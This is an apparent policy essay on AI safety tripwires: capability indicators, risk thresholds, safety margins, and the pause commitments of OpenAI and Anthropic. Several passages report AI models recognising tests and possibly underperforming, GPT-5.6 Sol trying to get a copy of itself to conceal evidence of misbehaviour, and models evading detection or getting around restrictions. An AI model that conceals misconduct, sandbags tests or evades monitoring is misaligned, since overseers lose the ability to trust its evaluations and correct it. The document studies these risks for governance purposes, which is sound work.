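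Besides cheating, a shortage of hard enough tasks makes time horizons difficult to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes METR's earlier estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound. METR has said that the task set it was then using could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not reliably show whether a model had passed a threshold of 40 hours.

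Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of "two doublings" could represent very different amounts of progress depending on where it starts.

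Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task, that few tasks punish mistakes, and that none involves working with other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the suspicion that benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice. The company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If success rates fall as tasks get longer, the agents' 50 per cent horizon on that work was under four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such internal data that the well-known charts are badly misleading. Yet OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23 per cent seven months earlier, so the measure that looks more reassuring was also rising quickly.

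METR extended its test set in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks extend the range that the tests can measure, but open-ended tasks need human graders, who are slower than automated scoring and may disagree.

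### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability or follow the rules more carefully than usual. Either would make the indicator understate the risk.

There is better evidence on how often models recognise tests than on how often this changes their behaviour. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time. The human baseline was 92 per cent, and guessing would score 50 per cent. That model is now old, but METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it gave no rate.

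### Estimated risk

A risk estimate gives how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which the other indicators show only indirectly. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that starts with a scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a company. Analysts estimate how often such groups try, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how much a model with a given test score would change each number.

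The estimate can rise even if the model stays the same, for instance because more criminals start using it or defences get worse. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting such changes.

Small errors in the estimate for each step can produce a large error for the whole attack. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If the true figure for each step is 60 per cent, it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. A tripwire at 5 per cent falls between these results, and few experts could defend choosing 50 per cent over 60. Most current risk models also treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. There is no agreed way to combine test results, past incidents and expert opinion into one estimate.

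Many developers estimate only how much risk a new model adds to some baseline, rather than the total. If the baseline is the previous model, risk can build up unnoticed. Eight models that each add 10 per cent to the risk will more than double it, although each increase looks small. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies use different baselines, so outsiders can't easily add up or compare their estimates.

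### Incidents and near misses

An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score because it has already happened. It can also change how a company allocates its staff. OpenAI recorded a 77 per cent rise in the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment between January and September 2026, with faster growth after it responded to the Hugging Face incident in July.

Counting only actual harm is too late to prevent the first catastrophe, so developers also have to count near misses, such as attempts by a model to get around its restrictions. Even then, a low count can be weak evidence of safety. If testers see no incidents in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or about 3,000 incidents a day for a model that runs a million times a day.

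Records kept outside the developer are poor. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. Companies may also prefer to publicise successes over failures.

A falling incident count can also be a bad sign. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the company had caught such overt behaviour. It could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A tripwire that stops work when incidents rise wouldn't trigger in that case. Checking whether a model has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says a traditional test before release can't provide.

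### The rate of AI progress

Faster progress shortens the warning that every other indicator gives. If a developer sets a trigger a year ahead of a dangerous capability and progress then doubles in speed, the developer gets only six months of warning. The concern is greatest when AI causes the acceleration, since each model could then help build the next one sooner.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI progress has two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

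METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating its progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that the rate of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. The second finding counts against using compute alone as a tripwire, since progress can double for other reasons.

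The threshold of two is in the middle of METR's range, so people can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. In August 2026 the company said it had not. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

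Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased internal models. Recognising a change of pace also takes time. The trend in Anthropic's test scores steepened around October 2025, and METR's report appeared 13 months later.

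Some indicators track the automation of research more directly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold at which a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI has since asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. The survey measures opinion rather than output, but it suggests that the company may be close to that threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track and publish indicators of this kind.

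### Measuring danger and safeguards together

A capability is more dangerous when a model's safeguards are weak, so Campos and colleagues use two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures a source of danger, such as a model's score on hacking exercises. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed each month.

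Developers pair each indicator threshold with a required level of control. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60 per cent, the developer must protect its weights to level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Together, the two thresholds would keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

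The tripwire is then the gap between the safeguards a model needs and those it has. In the example, work on a model that scores 70 per cent may continue at security level 3 but must stop at level 2. Work could also stop without any change in the model, for instance if an audit found that the model's security was worse than the developer thought. Work can resume once the gap is closed.

This is a better design than a tripwire on capability alone, though it needs two good measurements instead of one. A safeguard that defeats every attack testers know about may still fail against a new one. Campos and colleagues also acknowledge that it is still hard to link test scores, safeguards and harm numerically. Their 60 per cent figure illustrates the method, and nobody has shown that it is the right threshold for a pause.

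### Combining weak indicators

One reply to all these problems is that a tripwire can use several imperfect indicators instead of one perfect one. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous. Suppose also that three indicators each flag 60 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Work stops if | Dangerous models stopped, out of 5 | Safe models stopped, out of 95 |
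|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator flags the model | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Any of the three flags it | 4.7 | 25.7 |
| At least two flag it | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| All three flag it | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Stopping on any flag catches nearly every dangerous model, but it also causes more than five false alarms for each one caught. A company that had to halt that often would soon press for higher thresholds. Requiring two flags catches more dangerous models than relying on one indicator, with fewer false alarms per catch, but it still misses more than a third of them.

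The calculation depends heavily on the indicators failing independently. If all three are capability tests and the model can detect that all of them are tests, they may fail together and be little more useful than one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, should reduce the noise from any one benchmark but can't remove an error they all share. A general index can also hide a sharp rise in one dangerous skill. It is safer to combine indicators that fail for different reasons, such as a capability test, an audit of the safeguards and a search of the logs for near misses.

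A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive by starting with a milder response. One flag could require further testing within a fixed number of days, and a second could stop the work. The extra testing plays the same role as the smaller catch in a fishery's ramp. Waiting for the tests is acceptable only if the harm is unlikely to occur while they are running.

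## Where to set the threshold and how much margin to leave

After choosing an indicator, a developer has to decide at what reading to stop work. This requires a limit, which is the capability level at which the expected harm becomes unacceptable, and a trigger set far enough below it that work stops before the limit is reached.

### From acceptable harm to a capability limit

Most frontier developers start from a capability when they set a threshold, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting from the harm instead. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's capabilities could lead to that harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed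 the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A regulator decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Each group's chance can then rise by 1 in 100,000, so the limit is a model that doubles it. If intelligence services then discovered that a hundred groups were trying, the limit would drop to a model that raises each group's chance by 10%. A developer that looked only at capabilities would have no reason to change its threshold.

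Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such values, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

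These precedents don't supply a number for AI. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Maritime regulators tried to derive a figure from how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit. This method would work poorly for AI because many of its possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a developer's revenue.

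The right threshold also depends on how many dangers it covers and over what period. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single threshold of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that sets a separate threshold for each kind of attack should therefore make each one stricter as its list grows, to keep the total risk from rising. A twelve-month period suits a business, but it could leave out a weapon that takes several years to build.

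Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to use risk thresholds directly in decisions about training and release. Society cares about harm, and a capability is only a proxy for it. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also shows whether a company tolerates far more risk from hacking than from biology. Finally, a company that has set an acceptable level of risk in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

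Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. A fixed threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which the uncertainty makes easy to defend. Somebody must also decide how much to pay to save a life, though Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

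They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. If a risk estimate suggests that a capability threshold is too lax, a company may keep the threshold anyway because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or because the capability is very useful.

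Developers have made little progress on the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Özcan writes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves.

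### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to put numbers into a risk model. They wanted a common minimum threshold for all frontier developers, whose own thresholds are hard to compare. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's describes what a model can do.

For each kind of attack, they calculate yearly harm as

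harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For each kind of attack, the calculation subtracts the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that would occur with it. It then adds up the differences and multiplies the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers.

Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, is an example. The calculation starts with 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 per cent succeed. Each success causes $10,000 of harm, for a total of $80 billion. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, adds 20 per cent more attempts, or 16 million, and 12 per cent of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year. The harm from the original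 attempts is the same with or without the model, so it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other.

The added harm across ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year under public access. The table shows how this total changes with the form of release.

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
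| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the damage threshold in California's SB 53, which covers AI risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. The comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small crimes.

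The starting point of $500 billion for all cybercrime comes from outside research, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues label nearly everything else as their own assumption, including how the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds of attack, how many attempts AI adds, and every exposure factor. One success rate, 60 per cent for attacks on large companies, comes from a test of Mythos Preview. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent, and they do not resolve the difference. The lower figure would cut the harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

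The result for public access holds even if the estimates behind it are far off. It is still $13.6 billion at the bottom of the range for total cybercrime, and it stays well above $1 billion even if defenders use AI to cancel out all the extra low-skill crime. The result for vetted customers is much less reliable because it depends on guesses about how many criminals would get past the vetting.

But the calculation doesn't show the capability at which harm becomes unacceptable. With the success rate against large companies set to zero, the added harm is still $49.9 billion, so it is far above $1 billion before the model has the capability the threshold is supposed to detect. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

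One proposed threshold uses a test in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole attack even once within 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had done so. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 runs out of 10, and Mythos Preview later did so in 6 out of 10. Setting the threshold at any success is easier to justify than choosing a success rate such as 5 per cent.

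Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, so the requirement adds no protection. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and ten runs are too few to prevent it. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten. Testers would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

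### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but decline to put numbers into it. Analysts can check a cyber estimate against breach reports and records of software flaws. In biology, there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to correct their estimates against.

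Current tests also focus too much on questions about planning, which models already answer very well. An attacker would have to choose an agent, acquire it, possibly enhance it, prepare it for use, deliver it and avoid detection. If an attacker would get through the planning stage 80 per cent of the time without help, even perfect advice raises the chance of overall success by only a quarter. Physical work and hands-on skill are harder barriers, and few good tests measure how much AI helps with them.

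That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker may have several ways past a barrier. If three independent routes to a material each have a 10 per cent chance of working, someone who tries them all has a 27 per cent chance of getting it. AI design tools and automated laboratories may also replace some of the hands-on work with tasks that mainly require information, which models are better at providing.

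Anthropic came closest to testing the whole process in a set of trials where people wrote plans with and without a model's help. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help as a result.

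Anterola and colleagues describe a usable threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates thousands of times to reflect the uncertainty. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of the results, if the increase came from the difficult physical stages. But nobody has collected those estimates in a standard form that covers every stage.

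A developer without a number to work from still has to set a threshold before it continues. It has to use expert judgement, as Karnofsky did with his 10 per cent chance of success for a novice, and leave a wider margin because that judgement may be wrong.

### A speed limit for AI research

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. A developer would cross it if AI progressed at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. They don't use expected harm because such automation has no precedent and could make every other AI risk grow faster, so there is no single path to harm that they could model.

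OpenAI's policy sets its threshold at a fivefold speed-up in progress lasting "several months". Anthropic's sets it at a doubling, which can be read as a doubling over a year. If "several months" means three, then three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double speed also produces 12 extra months, so the two thresholds are equivalent on this measure. Google DeepMind's threshold is vague enough to fit both.

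Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, measured between two models from 2024 and 2025, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, but the threshold had not been crossed. The earlier trend has to be measured over a fixed period, because if developers kept updating it, a steady acceleration would also raise the baseline and might never count as a break from the trend.

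A fivefold threshold could easily be crossed too late. If progress ran at four times its old speed for a year, the developer would make four years' worth of progress without crossing it. The measurement also lags, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. Anterola and colleagues present the threshold as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, which is a different goal from giving early warning. A developer that wants early warning would do better to count the extra months of progress as they accumulate, whatever the speed.

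### How much margin to leave

Even a correct limit fails if the stop takes effect after the model has passed it. Let L be the number of days between the moment the indicator crosses the trigger and the moment the work actually stops. If the indicator doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. To keep it from passing the limit,

trigger ≤ limit ÷ 2^(L/d)

The delay between crossing a threshold and completing a pause can easily reach 90 days. If a developer tests once a month, a crossing can go unnoticed for 30 days. Running and checking the tests might take another 15 days, making a decision 30 days, and winding down the work 15 days. METR put the doubling time of its time horizon at 89 days in January 2026, while later estimates are closer to 120 days. The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of the limit.

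| Delay before the stop takes effect | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84% | 79% |
| 90 days | 59% | 50% |
| 180 days | 35% | 25% |
| 365 days | 12% | 6% |

If the limit were a time horizon of 40 hours and the delay 90 days, the trigger would be about 24 hours at the slower pace and 20 at the faster one. Cutting the delay to 30 days would raise the trigger to 34 and 32 hours, respectively. A developer that wants a later trigger can therefore justify one by testing more often and deciding faster.

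Testing only finished models makes the delay longer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about 73 days after Opus 4.5. If tests are 73 days apart instead of 30, the total delay in the example grows from 90 to 133 days, and at the slower pace the trigger falls from 59 to 46 per cent of the limit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, addresses this by having developers run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute. Developers follow the code voluntarily, as one way to comply with the AI Act.

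The formula also assumes that the indicator measures the model's full capability. If the true capability is k times the measured value, the developer also has to divide the trigger by k. In the simulated network attack, giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. If testers use a tenth of the tokens an attacker could use, k might be about 1.6 on a similar indicator. A trigger at 59 per cent of the limit would then drop to 37 per cent, and one at 50 per cent would drop to 31 per cent.

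Random error needs a separate allowance, like the buffer fisheries managers add above their stock limits. If the typical error is 20 per cent, the fisheries formula divides the trigger by another 1.39, which lowers it from 37 per cent to 27. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar precaution of comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. A developer that does this has already allowed for random error and shouldn't also lower the trigger to account for it.

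Nuclear engineers also separate these allowances. According to the OECD, a plant has an adequate safety margin if a deliberately pessimistic prediction stays within the regulator's criterion, and the regulator sets that criterion cautiously enough to make the chance of failure negligible. The pessimism allows for errors in the prediction, and the cautious criterion leaves room before actual failure. When a company reports only one number, outsiders can't tell whether it has made either allowance.

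According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code requires developers to leave a safety margin that reflects gaps in the evaluations and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. Raman and colleagues go further, arguing that some thresholds should ignore safeguards entirely, because users can bypass nearly all of today's safeguards or remove them with further training.

For models with open weights, which a developer can't recall, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. They offer no calculation, so it is a coincidence that this is close to what the formula gives for a 90-day delay and an 89-day doubling time. The rule depends heavily on the choice of test. On one virology test, experts score about 22 per cent, so the threshold would be 11 per cent. GPT-4o scored about 30 per cent in 2024, and the best models now reach 52 per cent. A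 developer using that test would have had to stop years ago, before anyone had good evidence that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption of steady growth. Suppose a developer sets its trigger at 59 per cent of the limit because the indicator has been doubling every 120 days. If the doubling time drops to 60 days just as the model crosses the trigger, the indicator will be at 168 per cent of the limit when the stop takes effect. AI that speeds up AI research could cause such a change. A cautious developer would use the fastest growth rate it considers plausible, even if the recent average is slower.

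### The cost of a false alarm

A wide margin stops more work that would have been harmless. A developer or regulator can weigh the two errors with a simple rule, which is to stop when

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of stopping

Dividing both sides by the size of the harm gives the probability at which a stop becomes worthwhile. If stopping costs $5 billion and the harm would cost $1 trillion, that probability is 0.5 per cent. The next table gives the probability for other values of the two costs.

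| Size of the harm | Stopping costs $5 billion | Stopping costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.05% | 0.2% |

People who agree about a model can therefore disagree by a factor of 400 about when to stop it. If the probability of harm rises in proportion to the indicator, someone who thinks the harm would be ten times as large would set the threshold at a tenth of the value. An indicator that doubles every 120 days takes about 13 months to grow tenfold, so that person would stop the work about 13 months sooner. A tenfold disagreement about the probability has the same effect. Either difference in timing is much larger than the 90 days the margin was meant to cover, so refining the margin does little until people roughly agree on the harm.

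The threshold also depends on who calculates it, because the developer bears most of the cost of stopping while the public bears most of the harm from continuing. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage it causes would stop at a probability of harm ten times as high as if it expected to pay for all of it. This is one reason to let a regulator set the acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so, though they want companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

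The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If a stop prevents only 15 per cent, as in the earlier example where competitors cancel half its benefit, the probability needed to justify stopping rises from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent.

Some people reject this kind of weighing for the worst harms. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the view that certain risks are intolerable and call for prohibition. Prohibition avoids putting a value on a catastrophe, but it is harder to apply to AI models than to landmines. Inspectors can recognise a landmine, but a model has only some probability of causing a catastrophe. A rule against any chance of catastrophe would ban nearly all advanced AI, and a rule against a substantial chance would still have to specify what probability counts as substantial.

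### Breakout time

In the margin formula, the trigger comes L days before the limit whatever the doubling time, so a rule can set the margin as a length of time. The EU's code includes a mild version of this, in which developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each date.

A September 2026 proposal for an international pause bases its threshold on breakout time, an idea from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The proposal would limit how capable an AI model anyone may have, so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the most capable model allowed would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. A model would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help people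 carry out a biological attack.

The margin is measured in time because AI speeds up its own development. Going from 80 to 100 per cent of a dangerous capability may take much less time than going from 60 to 80, because the model at 80 per cent is a better research assistant. A model could be harmless in itself and still leave inspectors too little time to catch someone secretly training a successor. The target is two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong and governments would need at least one year to react.

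Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips anyone may hold or by destroying the weights of the most capable models. These measures are partly interchangeable, since a less capable starting model would allow a higher limit on chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, a team could get further with the same chips, so regulators might have to lower the permitted capability and order the destruction of a model that had been legal the day before. Most tripwires keep the same threshold when the technology changes.

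The proposal is demanding by its own estimates. It estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, so today's leading models would already exceed the threshold. Open models are six to eight months behind the leaders, and nobody can reliably destroy weights already downloaded. Even if governments eliminated every closed model ahead of the open ones, the breakout time would be only about 18 to 32 months at the current pace. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the required time.

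Breakout time is also much harder to measure for AI than for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and count centrifuges, and having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the other half quicker to produce. For AI, somebody has to forecast how fast a hidden team could progress with tools that don't exist yet. Tripwires were appealing partly because people could agree on one without agreeing on a forecast, and a threshold set in years of breakout time loses that advantage. The idea may be most practical as a check on an ordinary capability threshold. The trigger is too high if some credible estimates of the time from the trigger to the danger are shorter than the delay before a stop takes effect.

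## Whether crossing a threshold obliges anyone to stop

A well-placed threshold reduces harm only if somebody has to stop when the indicator crosses it. At the leading AI companies, that obligation comes mostly from policies they write, interpret and amend themselves. OpenAI's policy includes an explicit order to halt development. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. Google DeepMind relies largely on its own judgement. European regulators can order a company to take a model off the market, while American state laws mainly require companies to publish a policy.

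### OpenAI's order to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

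OpenAI can keep developing a model that reaches High under strict security, but cannot release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This reopening condition is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI can satisfy it by writing a standard. The company must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but it decides for itself whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough even for High models.

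A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, but that last condition only requires OpenAI to exceed the safeguards of the least careful competitor.

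In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that its unreleased model Astra might already be Critical in cyber and that the company needed a broader approach than the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI suspended some of its work that summer, as the next section describes, but it was revising the rule when the rule first applied.

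The August statement also contains a smaller tripwire with a firmer obligation. When monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

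Anthropic kept this commitment for more than two years but loosened the rules around it. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. It said that frequent testing had come at the expense of better testing and that the science couldn't support a precise buffer. In May 2025 it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

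Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the unconditional pledge. The timing doesn't prove that this difficulty led Anthropic to drop the pledge.

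Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself matters most for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, which probably means level 4 on RAND's security scale. For its own models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold, fall short of its own recommendation and continue without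 breaking its policy.

The policy still requires a delay in some circumstances, but only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Whether a delay is required also depends on what competitors are doing.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it has to do with a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
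| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards reduce risk as much as theirs |
| At least one has such a model, or soon will, and can't show that it is safe | No duty to delay |
| Too little information to tell | Use its best judgement |

The second row is hard to satisfy because a single careless competitor removes the duty. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 per cent chance of providing strong evidence of safety, all five would do so only 33 per cent of the time. The third row also describes what is probably the most dangerous situation.

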